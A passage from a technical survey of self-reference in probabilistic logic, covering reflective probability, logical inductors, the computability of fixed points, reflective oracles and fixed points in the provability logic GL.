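When p = 1, G is equivalent to Pr(G) < 1. If P(G) were below 1, then Pr(G) < 1 would have probability 1, and so would G. Hence P(G) = 1. P therefore also assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) < 1, which is false as a statement about P. The reflection principle allows this because P(Pr(φ) < 1) = 1 implies only that P(φ) ≤ 1.

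P also assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) > 0.9, Pr(G) > 0.99, and so on. No real number is below 1 and above every number in this sequence, but any finite number of these conditions have a common solution, so the whole list is consistent by the same argument as before. A complete theory that contains the list describes a number system with infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. In such a system, Pr(G) can be 1 minus an infinitesimal. When p = 0.3, Pr(G) is likewise infinitesimally below 0.3 in theories with a total weight of 0.3.

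As a result, P can give a general statement probability 0 while giving each of its instances probability 1. For each ordinary whole number n, the sentence "Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n" has probability 1. But the sentence "for every whole number n, Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n" has probability 0, because it implies that Pr(G) is at least 1. In a number system with infinitesimals, "every whole number" includes infinitely large ones, and the inequality fails for some of these.

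In the discussion of the announcement, one author called the lack of exact statements a modest limitation, comparable to the rule that programmers should not rely on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers. Another participant described a decision problem where infinitesimals could lead to a worse choice. Let G have the threshold 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and action B always pays 5. If G is treated as independent of the choice of action, A has an expected payoff of 9. Suppose the agent chooses B with probability 1 and Pr(A) is infinitesimal. The reflection principle does not constrain the ratio of Pr(G ∧ A) to Pr(A), since both are infinitesimal. If the ratio is above 0.5, the expected payoff conditional on A is below 5, so an agent that compares conditional payoffs chooses B. If this example is right, coherence and reflection are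 not enough to determine a P that such an agent should use.

### What P cannot know about itself

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) studies a minimal axiom system for probabilities of sentences that may themselves be about probabilities. It shows that one cannot consistently add the axiom "if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1". The proof uses a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, then by the new axiom "Pr(λ) = 1" would also have probability 1. That sentence implies ¬λ, so ¬λ would have probability 1 too, which is impossible. The system therefore proves that λ does not have probability 1, and so it proves λ. But everything the system proves has probability 1, so λ has probability 1, a contradiction. The assignment P of Christiano and colleagues violates the new axiom at this sentence, which is G with p = 1, because P(G) = 1 but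 P gives "Pr(G) = 1" probability 0.

Let R be the sentence of L′ stating that Pr is coherent and obeys the reflection principle for all φ, a and b. According to the *Walkthrough*, the 2013 paper showed that a reflective P cannot assign R probability 1. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves the stronger result that P(R) must be 0.

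The sentence G with p = 1 gives a short argument that P(R) = 0. If R holds and Pr(G) < 1, then by the principle "Pr(G) < 1" has probability 1 under Pr. By coherence, so does G, which contradicts Pr(G) < 1. So R implies Pr(G) = 1, and hence ¬G. But P(¬G) = 0, so P(R) = 0. The impossibility result came from an attempt to strengthen a probabilistic logic by repeatedly conditioning on its own reflection principle, which requires the principle to have positive probability.

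One remedy is to require only that the expected value of Pr(φ) equal P(φ), so that overestimates and underestimates can cancel. For the sentence G with p = 1, this would allow P(G) = 1/2, with Pr(G) equally likely to be 0 or 1. A proof posted in 2015, which its author described as not yet vetted, constructs a system of expected values that obeys a principle of this kind and is certain that it does. However, such a system can be very unsure of its own values.

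Another limitation of the original theorem is that nothing in the language defines Pr, which is only a symbol for a function P that exists outside the language. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which reports joint work with Sam Eisenstat, constructs a formula defining a coherent distribution D that obeys the reflection principle for that same formula. Because the language now defines D, T may prove facts about D that contradict the interval statements needed for Kakutani's theorem. To prevent this, the definition of D starts with a search for a proof in T that D does not take some finite list of values. If it finds one, D takes exactly those values. T could then prove that D takes them, which would make T inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot rule out any finite list, so the interval statements are always consistent with T and the map has nonempty values.

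If the search finds nothing, D follows a reflective assignment, which a machine with a halting oracle can compute. This step removes the infinitesimals by replacing each sentence's probability with the real number infinitely close to it. The construction makes it hard for T to prove anything useful about D. If T is strong enough, it cannot prove that D is reflective, because D would then give probability 1 to its own reflection principle, as it does to everything T proves. The oracle is needed because a machine without one cannot compute a coherent assignment to arbitrary precision. Such a machine could otherwise refine the approximation for each sentence until the possible values excluded 0 or 1. That would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no machine without an oracle can do for theories of this kind.

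### A new liar sentence every day

A logical inductor is computable, so sentences about its prices can be written in the language of arithmetic without a new symbol. For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that is provably equivalent to Pₙ(χₙ) < p, where Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n.

Unlike G, each χₙ has a truth value that a machine can determine by running the algorithm up to day n and checking the price. The list of established sentences eventually includes χₙ or its negation, and the price of χₙ then converges to 1 or 0. The paradox concerns only the price on day n, because χₙ is true if that price is below p and false otherwise.

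Garrabrant and colleagues prove in their Paradox Resistance theorem that for every rational p strictly between 0 and 1, Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p. To see why, let p = 0.8 and suppose that the price of χₙ on day n is at most 0.78 on infinitely many days. A trader could order

min(1, 50 × max(0, 0.8 − V))

shares, where V is the price. It buys a full share at 0.78 or less and nothing at 0.8 or more. Whenever it buys anything, the price is below 0.8 and χₙ is true, so each share eventually gains more than 20 cents. To limit its risk, the trader scales down its orders so that it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. It can then never be down by more than 80 cents, but its gains grow without limit, because its shares keep settling and it keeps buying more. This trader would exploit the market. A similar trader that sells above 0.8 rules out prices of 0.82 or more on infinitely many days.

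The same argument works with a margin of 2⁻ⁿ on day n instead of 0.02, because a trader can compute that margin efficiently. So the price is within 2⁻ⁿ of 0.8 on all but finitely many days n.

The theorem depends on the traders' continuity. The discontinuous trader from earlier, with its threshold moved to 0.8, would profit from χₙ every day, so no logical inductor could exist if such traders were allowed. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others orders nothing at some price in between, and the price can settle there.

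The price of χₙ can't always settle on the same side of 0.8. If it were exactly 0.8 every day, every χₙ would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them. If it were always just below 0.8, every χₙ would be true, and a trader could profit by buying them. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the fraction of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often. In Yudkowsky's example, P splits its weight between theories where the probability is just below 0.3 and theories where it is not. A logical inductor's price is instead sometimes just below 0.8 and sometimes not, in a pattern no efficient trader can exploit.

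### What Brouwer's theorem contributes

Suppose one trader orders 100 × (0.8 − V) shares of χₙ, where V is the price, and another sells 0.1 shares regardless of price. Their orders cancel at V = 0.799, which is a fixed point of the price-adjustment map. MarketMaker searches for a price near such a point using only the orders. A price of 0.799 makes χₙ true, so the seller loses about 2 cents.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees only this balance between one day's prices and the orders placed at them. If nobody traded in χₙ, every price from 0 to 1 would be a fixed point, including prices far from 0.8. The price has to approach 0.8 because some trader would otherwise make unlimited gains over many days. Paradox Resistance therefore follows from the logical induction criterion, without Brouwer's theorem. The diagonal lemma only supplies the sentences χₙ.

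Paradox Resistance does not cover p = 1, but similar reasoning does. If the price stayed below 1 by some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a buyer could exploit the market, so the price converges to 1. A second trader could sell χₙ only at prices above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, increasing its order to one full share at a price of 1. It can lose at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or $1 in total. On any day when the price is exactly 1, χₙ is false and the trader gains $1, so this can happen on only finitely many days. After that, every χₙ is true and its price is slightly below 1. The gap is an ordinary positive number that shrinks toward 0, so no infinitesimals are needed. For the single sentence G, by contrast, the fixed number Pr(G) has to differ from 1 by less than every positive rational number.

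### Introspection with shrinking margins

The Introspection theorem covers sentences about prices in general. It applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ. Suppose we ask whether the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.8. For any efficiently computable positive margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are positive errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that:

- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between 0.6 + δₙ and 0.8 − δₙ, then the price of "0.6 < Pₙ(φₙ) < 0.8" on day n is above 1 − εₙ.
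- If Pₙ(φₙ) is at most 0.6 − δₙ or at least 0.8 + δₙ, then that price is below εₙ.

With a margin of 0.01, a price of 0.7 falls under the first case and a price of 0.5 under the second. A price of 0.605 falls under neither, so the theorem gives no guarantee about it. The interval's ends can change from day to day and can depend on the prices.

The margins are there because traders must be continuous. A trader can use today's price of φₙ in its formulas, so if the price is well inside the interval, the trader can buy the sentence stating that the price is inside, which is certain to pay $1. But it must increase its order gradually as the price moves away from the edge of the interval. Each liar sentence χₙ states that its own price is below p, and that price stays so close to the edge at p that the theorem never forces it towards 0 or 1.

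Conditions on future prices also need continuous thresholds. Let φₙ be equivalent to the claim that its own price on some later day will be below 0.5. Given that this later price is at least 0.5, φₙ is certainly false despite that price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state their Self-Trust theorem with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 just above the threshold. Roughly, given that a sentence's later price will be above 0.95, with the condition weighted this way, today's probability for the sentence is at least about 0.95. Conditioning on a later price of exactly 0.5 gives φₙ a very low probability, but conditioning on a later price extremely close to 0.5 gives it a probability of about 0.5.

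The principle of Christiano and colleagues holds for every sentence of L′ at once and at every positive rational margin, but the assignment that satisfies it is uncomputable. A logical inductor's prices are computable, but the Introspection theorem describes them only in the long run, along sequences of sentences that a machine can generate efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the prices will already be right for a particular sentence on a particular day.

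## How much of a fixed point can be computed

A machine that looks for a fixed point of a map f might return a point that f moves by less than some small ε, return a point within ε of a true fixed point, or compute a fixed point exactly, by supplying its coordinates to any requested precision. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) calls the first a weak approximation and the second a strong one. A weak approximation can be far from every fixed point, even in one dimension. On the interval from 0 to 1, the map f(x) = x + 0.001(1 − x) moves the point 0 by only 0.001, but its only fixed point is 1. If a smaller positive factor replaces 0.001, f moves 0 even less, but the only fixed point is still 1.

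A machine that can compute f to any precision can always find an almost-fixed point. It goes through the points with rational coordinates, estimates how far f moves each one, and stops when the movement is certainly below ε. The search ends because every point close enough to a fixed point passes the test. Brouwer's best-known theorem has no constructive proof, although he helped to found intuitionism, which accepts only such proofs. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2012) points out that Brouwer noticed that the approximate version has a constructive proof.

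No machine can get close to a fixed point of every map if its only input is approximate values of the map. Suppose that f moves every point in the middle third of [0, 1] by the same tiny amount s, and that this movement rises steadily to 0.1 at the left end and falls steadily to −0.1 at the right end. The fixed point is to the right of 2/3 if s is positive and to the left of 1/3 if s is negative. When s = 0, a machine that has to locate a fixed point to within 0.1 must give its answer after reading f to only finite precision. The values it has read are also consistent with a tiny s of either sign, and its answer is wrong for at least one of them.

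Potgieter (2008) notes in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* that every computable map of the interval to itself has a computable fixed point. If f fixes some rational number, that number is computable. If it fixes none, a machine can determine in finite time whether f(q) is above or below q for each rational q, so it can compute a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. The proof shows that a suitable machine exists, but not which case applies.

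### Computable maps of the square without a computable fixed point

In two dimensions, even a computable map can lack a computable fixed point. Orevkov in 1963 and Baigger in 1985 constructed such maps of the square. Uncomputable maps with no computable fixed point are easy to find, for example the map that moves every point halfway towards a point with uncomputable coordinates.

Both constructions can start from a theorem of Stephen Kleene about binary trees. A binary tree is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every prefix of its members. By weak Kőnig's lemma, every infinite binary tree has an infinite branch. Kleene found an infinite binary tree that has no computable infinite branch, even though a program can decide which strings belong to the tree.

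Each string stands for the interval of numbers whose binary digits begin with it. Consider a list of the intervals for all strings that drop out of Kleene's tree. The digits of any computable number between 0 and 1 eventually form a string that has dropped out, so the listed intervals cover every such number. They don't cover all the numbers between 0 and 1, because they miss those given by the tree's infinite branches. The rectangles formed from pairs of listed intervals likewise cover every computable point of the square.

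Orevkov works through the rectangles one by one to define a map that sends every computable point of the square to its edge and leaves points on the edge in place. He then rotates the square by 90 degrees. Any fixed point of the combined map would have to lie on the edge, but the rotation moves every point there, so the combined map has no fixed point. No continuous map of the whole square can send every point to the edge while leaving the edge in place, and the same is true of a disc and its rim. Orevkov's map is possible because it is defined only at computable points and has no continuous extension to the rest of the square.

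Baigger's map is continuous on the whole square, and a machine can compute its values to any precision. Each stage of the construction takes as its target the first point on the diagonal that the rectangles listed so far don't cover, and the map moves points that lie well inside those rectangles towards it. Later stages alter the map only near the border of the region covered so far. In the end every covered point moves, and the fixed points are the points with at least one uncovered coordinate, which fill whole horizontal and vertical lines. The construction needs two dimensions because the direction of movement has to turn gradually from one target to the next. On a line, leftward movement can become rightward movement only by passing through zero, which would create a fixed point.

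Almost-fixed points of Baigger's map are as easy to find as those of any other computable map. By compactness, for every distance δ there is some ε such that any point the map moves by less than ε is within δ of a fixed point. But no machine can compute a suitable ε from δ. If one could, it could find a point within 1/4 of a fixed point, then a point less than 1/4 away from that one and within 1/8 of a fixed point, and so on. These points would converge at a known rate, so their limit would be a computable fixed point, which Baigger's map does not have.

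Brattka and colleagues show that, from dimension two upwards, finding a fixed point of a given continuous map is equivalent to finding an infinite branch of a given infinite binary tree. A machine that can call a solver for either problem once can solve the other. The problem is no easier if the map is known to stretch distances by at most some factor L above 1. If L is below 1, Banach's theorem applies, and applying the map repeatedly produces points that converge to the fixed point.

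### PPAD and FIXP

Maps from games and markets usually have explicit formulas, so the main question is how long the computation takes. Sperner's lemma suggests a method for finding almost-fixed points, the walk through doors and rooms. Each step is quick, but an accuracy of n decimal digits requires dividing each side of the triangle into roughly 10ⁿ pieces, and the walk may pass through a large share of the rooms.

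Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems of this kind, in which a path has one known end and the task is to find another. Finding an almost-fixed point is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it in polynomial time. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete, and the proof used a new discrete version of Brouwer's theorem, according to *Computing Nash Equilibria*. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists.

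With three or more players, exact equilibria can involve irrational probabilities, so algorithms usually look for an ε-equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Finding one is also PPAD-complete, and amounts to finding an almost-fixed point of a function that Nash used. Like the point 0 in the example above, an ε-equilibrium can be far from every exact solution. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) reports a result of Etessami and Yannakakis that in a three-player game, an ε-equilibrium can be at distance 1, the largest possible, from every exact equilibrium, even for exponentially small ε.

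They also showed that getting close to an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding which of two sums of square roots is larger. Such sums can be very close: √10 + √11 is about 6.47890 and √5 + √18 is about 6.47871. For sums with more terms, nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell which is larger.

The class FIXP contains the problems of finding exact fixed points of functions built from the arithmetic operations, max, min and rational constants. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) also describes a related class, FIXPₐ, where the answer is a rational point close to an exact fixed point. *Strong Approximations and Irrationality in Financial Networks with Financial Derivatives* (2021) cites a proof that such points can be computed with a polynomial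 amount of memory, though the running time may be exponential. The argument with the tiny movement s does not apply here, because a machine that has the formula can determine whether s is exactly 0. If the formulas multiply only by constants, the fixed points are rational and the problems are equivalent to those in PPAD.

### Why almost-fixed prices are enough

In logical induction, the traders' formulas and the price-adjustment map use only the operations allowed in FIXP. If a logical inductor needed prices at a fixed point of the map, or close to one, it would have to solve a FIXP problem every day. It needs only prices that the map leaves almost unchanged, which it can recognise as it searches through rational prices.

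Suppose that the price-adjustment map changes no price by more than η, and that the trader orders at most M shares of each sentence, with M at least 1. If the trader buys a sentence and the cut-off at $1 has no effect, the order equals the change in price, so it is at most η shares and can gain at most η dollars. If the cut-off does have an effect, the price is already within η of $1, so the order can gain at most Mη dollars. The same bounds hold for sales. With k sentences, the trader can gain at most kMη dollars in total, which is below the day's limit of 2⁻ⁿ dollars if η is small enough.

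The prices can still be far from any fixed point. A trader that orders 0.001(1 − V) shares at price V has the price-adjustment map from the start of this discussion, whose only fixed point is 1. At a price of 0, the trader can gain at most a tenth of a cent, so MarketMaker may keep the price at 0 up to day 9. The price must be at least about 0.012 on day 10 and at least about 0.969 on day 20. The early distance from the fixed point doesn't matter, because the logical induction criterion limits only what traders gain.

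### A search for reflective oracles

The reflection conditions must hold exactly. If a machine outputs 1 with probability even slightly above p, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, and this must hold for infinitely many queries at once. The proof from Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding such an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues remark that the answer probabilities initially seemed as if they might lie beyond every level of the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard scale of uncomputability.

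Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A machine can produce a sequence of guesses for each answer probability that converges to the right value, though no one can compute how long to wait. Halting is also limit computable, because a machine can guess "no" until the program halts and then switch to "yes". The guess changes at most once, but a "no" may still change later.

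Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all queries. A k-partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ between 0 and 1. There are 3 such oracles for k = 1, 25 for k = 2 and 729 for k = 3.

The test of a k-partial oracle runs each machine for at most k steps. If the machine makes one of the first k queries, and the oracle assigns that query the value v, the query returns 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ, returns 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, and otherwise aborts the run. Negative probabilities count as 0. Any other query also aborts the run. Aborted and unfinished runs produce no output, so the test gives lower estimates of the probabilities that the machine outputs 1 and 0. The margin of 2⁻ᵏ comes from Wyeth and colleagues. The 2016 paper uses half that margin, which is too small to ensure that the estimates never fall from one level to the next.

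The partial oracle passes if every one of its first k queries (M, p) meets two conditions:

- If the lower estimate for output 1 is greater than p, the assigned value is 1.
- If the lower estimate for output 0 is greater than 1 − p, the assigned value is 0.

This check takes bounded time because it runs k machines for k steps each, with finitely many possible coin flips and answers.

For example, the liar machine queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let v be the probability that the partial oracle answers 1 to this query. Once k is large enough for the query to be on the list and the machine's run to finish, the estimates for outputs 1 and 0 are 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ and v − 2⁻ᵏ. If either estimate is above 1/2, the partial oracle fails, because the conditions then require the answer that would make the machine give the other output. At k = 5, the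 only values of v that pass are 15/32, 16/32 and 17/32. At k = 10, all passing values are within 0.001 of 1/2.

The search builds a chain of partial oracles, each passing the check and extending the one before it. From level k to level k + 1, the values of the first k queries may change by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes, the search backtracks. Suppose the liar machine needs 20 steps to finish. Up to level 19 it produces no output, so any value passes, and the search might have settled on 0. At level 20, the value must be within 2⁻²⁰ of 1/2, and the search can't get there from 0 in one step. It then has to undo almost all its choices for this query.

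The search can always continue because a reflective oracle exists. For each k, we can round that oracle's answer probabilities to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The lower estimates never exceed the true probabilities, so if an estimate is above p, the true probability is too. The true oracle then answers 1 with certainty, and rounding leaves that 1 unchanged. The rounded oracles therefore pass every check, and successive ones differ by at most the permitted amount, so they form an infinite chain. Leike and colleagues describe their proof as constructive, but this step still depends on the fixed-point theorem.

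Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the search can return to that level only finitely often. For each k, the first k entries of the chain therefore stop changing after some unknown time. From level k on, the value of a query changes by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻² + … = 2⁻ᵏ in total, so the values along the final chain converge.

Their limit is a reflective oracle. Suppose a machine run with the limit outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Then the probability that it outputs 1 within some finite number of steps, using finitely many queries, is already greater than p. The lower estimates approach the true probability as k grows, so from some level on they exceed p and the check forces the value 1. The limit is therefore also 1. The same argument works for output 0.

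### No reflective oracle is computable

The waiting time can't be avoided, because no machine can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any desired precision. If one could, we could build a machine D that doesn't query the oracle but computes its probability of answering 1 to (D, 1/2), with an error of less than 1/3. D outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so it always halts and uses no randomness. If D outputs 1, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, so the computed value is above 2/3 and D outputs 0, a contradiction. If D outputs 0, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty, so the computed value is below 1/3 and D outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. The liar machine avoids this problem because it uses the oracle's random answer, whereas D computes the probability of that answer and so always gives the same output.

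Like Kleene's tree, the search tree can therefore be generated level by level by a machine and has infinite branches, but none of them is computable.

Reflective oracles also can't serve as halting oracles in general. There is no machine H that, with every reflective oracle, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 for each program that halts and 0 with probability above 1/2 for each program that doesn't. Suppose there were, and run H with a limit-computable reflective oracle O. Querying O about H at threshold 1/2 would then determine with certainty whether any given program halts. This makes it possible to compute each of O's answer probabilities to within 0.1. Take a guess from the sequence that converges to the probability, and write a program that halts if it finds a later guess that differs by more than 0.1. If the program never halts, according to O, the guess is within 0.1 of the limit.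 Otherwise, move on to a later guess and repeat. A machine with access to O could therefore compute O's answer to a question about itself and do the opposite, as D did.

The corollary printed by Leike and colleagues requires only that H output 1 with probability below 1/2 when a program doesn't halt. A machine that simulates the program and outputs 1 if it halts meets this requirement without an oracle, so the corollary is false as printed. Their proof works if H must output 0 when the program doesn't halt.

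The word "every" is essential too, because some reflective oracles do decide halting. An oracle can complete a looping machine differently on each input n, so some reflective oracle gives the machine probability 1 on input n if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A single query at threshold 1/2 is then enough to decide whether the nth program halts. Wyeth and colleagues use the same freedom to show that not all reflective oracles are limit computable. If the completions form a sequence of 0s and 1s that is not limit computable, the oracle can't be either.

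They also extend the search to any finite output alphabet and to oracles with a single cutoff for each machine and symbol. This adds three conditions to the check. First, for each machine and symbol, the values must never rise as the threshold rises. Second, at most one threshold for each machine and symbol may have a value other than 0 or 1. Third, for each machine, the highest thresholds with value 1, one for each symbol, must sum to at most 1, and the lowest thresholds with value 0 must sum to at least 1. With three symbols, for example, the highest thresholds with value 1 might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9, and the lowest with value 0 might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. As the list of queries grows, the gaps between these thresholds close, and in the limit the cutoffs sum to exactly 1.

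With such an oracle, the optimal strategies in any computable multiplayer game are also limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any noncomputable strategy or prediction is available with every reflective oracle.

### A predictor that belongs to its own class

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts a sequence of bits by mixing many hypotheses, giving less weight to those with longer descriptions. A predictor is optimal for a class of hypotheses if, for each hypothesis, it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Ideally the predictor would itself be in the class, so that it could model other predictors like itself.

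No computable predictor can give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each computable hypothesis gives it. Given any computable predictor, a machine can always choose a next bit to which the predictor gives probability at most 2/3, so the predictor gives the first n bits probability at most (2/3)ⁿ. The hypothesis that this machine generates the sequence is computable and gives those bits probability 1. If the fixed fraction were 1/1000, the predictor would fall below it after 18 bits.

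Ordinary Solomonoff induction enlarges the class to include hypotheses whose probabilities a machine can approximate from below, and whose total probability may fall as strings get longer. This class contains an optimal member, but its predictions for the next bit are only limit computable. As Kusum explains, a deterministic oracle doesn't help, because the optimal predictor for machines with the oracle makes predictions that those machines can't compute. A stronger oracle only moves the problem up a level.

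With a reflective oracle, the class consists of the completed output probabilities of all machines that use it. The optimal predictor belongs to this class, and machines with the oracle can compute its predictions to any precision. The contrary machine still exists. It can query the oracle on whether the predictor gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and output the opposite of the answer. But if the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle's answer may be random, and then so is the machine's output. Whenever the prediction is not exactly 1/2, the machine's bit is certain, and the predictor loses more than one bit relative to the hypothesis that describes the machine. If the fixed fraction for this hypothesis is 1/1000, the total expected loss is at most about 10 bits, so on average the prediction differs from 1/2 in fewer than 10 rounds. If the oracle is limit computable,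 so are the optimal predictor's predictions, which puts them at the same level of uncomputability as those of ordinary Solomonoff induction.

Kusum uses this closure to study incomplete models, such as the earlier one in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane used the ordinary predictor's forecasts to choose the odd bits of such a sequence so that the predictor never fully learns the rule. At infinitely many even positions, its probability for the correct bit is below some fixed number less than 1. A normalised version of the predictor does learn such deterministic rules.

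In Kusum's theorem, a model gives computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1, for every possible history. Let dₜ be the distance from the reflective predictor's forecast in round t to the permitted range. For every process that respects the bounds, computable or not,

2 × E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) × ln 2,

where E is the expected value, K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them. The distances therefore tend to 0 with probability 1. If K + C is 100, for example, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast misses the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

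The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself, which moves each forecast to the nearest permitted value. A machine with the oracle can compute these corrections, so the copy is one of the hypotheses in the predictor's class. Since the predictor is optimal, the copy can beat its total logarithmic score by at most (K + C) × ln 2 on any sequence. But under any process that respects the bounds, each correction improves the expected score by at least 2dₜ², so the corrections can't stay large. The argument doesn't work for the ordinary predictor, because its corrected copy may not be in its class.

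For the repeated bits, the theorem implies that the forecasts for the even positions converge to certainty, even if an adversary chooses the odd bits. It also covers rules that give only probabilities, such as "every even bit is 1 with probability 0.7". Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether their result for the normalised predictor extends to such rules. Kusum proves the corresponding result for the reflective predictor, but their question about the normalised predictor remains open.

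## Fixed points in provability logic

Some computable maps have no computable fixed point, and no reflective oracle is computable. The fixed-point equations of provability logic are much easier to solve. Each has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and a short calculation finds it.

### The logic GL and Löb's theorem

The formulas of GL consist of letters such as p and q, the contradiction ⊥, the usual connectives and the box. To read a formula as a sentence of arithmetic, replace each letter with any arithmetical sentence and each □A with the statement that Peano arithmetic proves A. The axioms are all propositional tautologies and all formulas of two further forms:

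- **Distribution:** □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If A → B and A are both provable, so is B.
- **Löb's axiom:** □(□A → A) → □A.

GL also has two rules. The first lets us infer B from A and A → B, and the second lets us infer □A from any theorem A. The formula □A → □□A, which means that whatever is provable is provably provable, follows from these axioms and rules.

Löb's axiom is the unusual one. The formula □A → A means that A is true if it is provable. This holds for every sentence A, because everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves □A → A only if it already proves A. Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955 to answer Leon Henkin's question about sentences equivalent to their own provability. If Peano arithmetic proves p ↔ □p, it proves □p → p, and therefore p. Substituting ⊥ for A gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The formula □⊥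 → ⊥ expresses consistency, so Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem starts from the assumption that Peano arithmetic proves □A → A. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B provably equivalent to □B → A. If B is provable, then so is □B → A, and so is □B, since Peano arithmetic can verify any proof of B. Hence A is provable too. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □B → □A. Together with the assumption, this gives □B → A, which is equivalent to B. Peano arithmetic therefore proves B, then □B, and finally A.

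In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that GL proves a formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every arithmetical interpretation of it. GL thus contains everything expressible in this restricted language that Peano arithmetic can prove about its own provability. No algorithm can decide in general whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

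### The theorem of de Jongh and Sambin

Suppose that A(p) is modalized in p, so that p occurs only inside boxes. Then there is a formula H that doesn't contain p, has no letters that are not in A(p), and satisfies

GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H),

where ⊢ means "proves". If another formula I satisfies the same condition, then GL proves H ↔ I. Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb*, call the first result the de Jongh–Sambin theorem and the second, on uniqueness, the de Jongh–Sambin–Bernardi theorem. According to *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017), Bernardi, Sambin and de Jongh discovered uniqueness independently.

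Both results carry over to arithmetic. The diagonal lemma produces many different sentences equivalent to their own unprovability, depending on how one codes formulas as numbers and builds the sentence. For any given provability predicate, Peano arithmetic proves all of these sentences equivalent to each other and to a sentence without self-reference.

Here are the solutions of three single equations and one pair, with ⊤ for any tautology:

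| Equation | What p is equivalent to | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | "p is not provable" | ¬□⊥: arithmetic is consistent |
| p ↔ □p | "p is provable" | ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | "not-p is provable" | □⊥: arithmetic is inconsistent |
| p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p | "q is provable", while q is equivalent to "p is provable" | ⊤ for both letters |

We can check the first solution by substituting ¬□⊥ for p. The equation then becomes the claim that arithmetic is consistent if and only if it does not prove its own consistency. The left-to-right direction is the second incompleteness theorem, and the right-to-left direction holds because an inconsistent theory proves everything. The third equation is the first one written for the negation of p, so its solution is the negation of the first solution. The last line needs a version of the theorem for several equations at once, which was already well known when *On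 the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) extended it to constructive logic.

### Solving an equation world by world

One can calculate these solutions with a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each world assigns every letter a truth value, and the connectives work as usual. The formula □A is true at a world if A is true at all worlds with lower numbers. There are no worlds below world 0, so every formula of the form □A is true there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0.

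In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite tree where each world sees the worlds below it on its branches. The truth of a formula without letters at a world depends only on the length of the longest path below that world, so checking chains is enough.

Take the equation p ↔ □¬p. At world 0 the box is true, so p must be true. At world 1, □¬p requires p to be false at world 0, where it is true. The box is therefore false, and so is p. World 0 remains visible from every higher world, so the box is false at all of them:

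| World | □¬p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | false |
| 3 | false | false |

The letter p is true only at world 0, and so is □⊥, so □⊥ is the solution. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, a page from an online mathematics encyclopedia, works out the first two equations with similar tables. For p ↔ ¬□p, p is false at world 0 and true from world 1 on, so the solution is ¬□⊥. For p ↔ □p, p is true everywhere.

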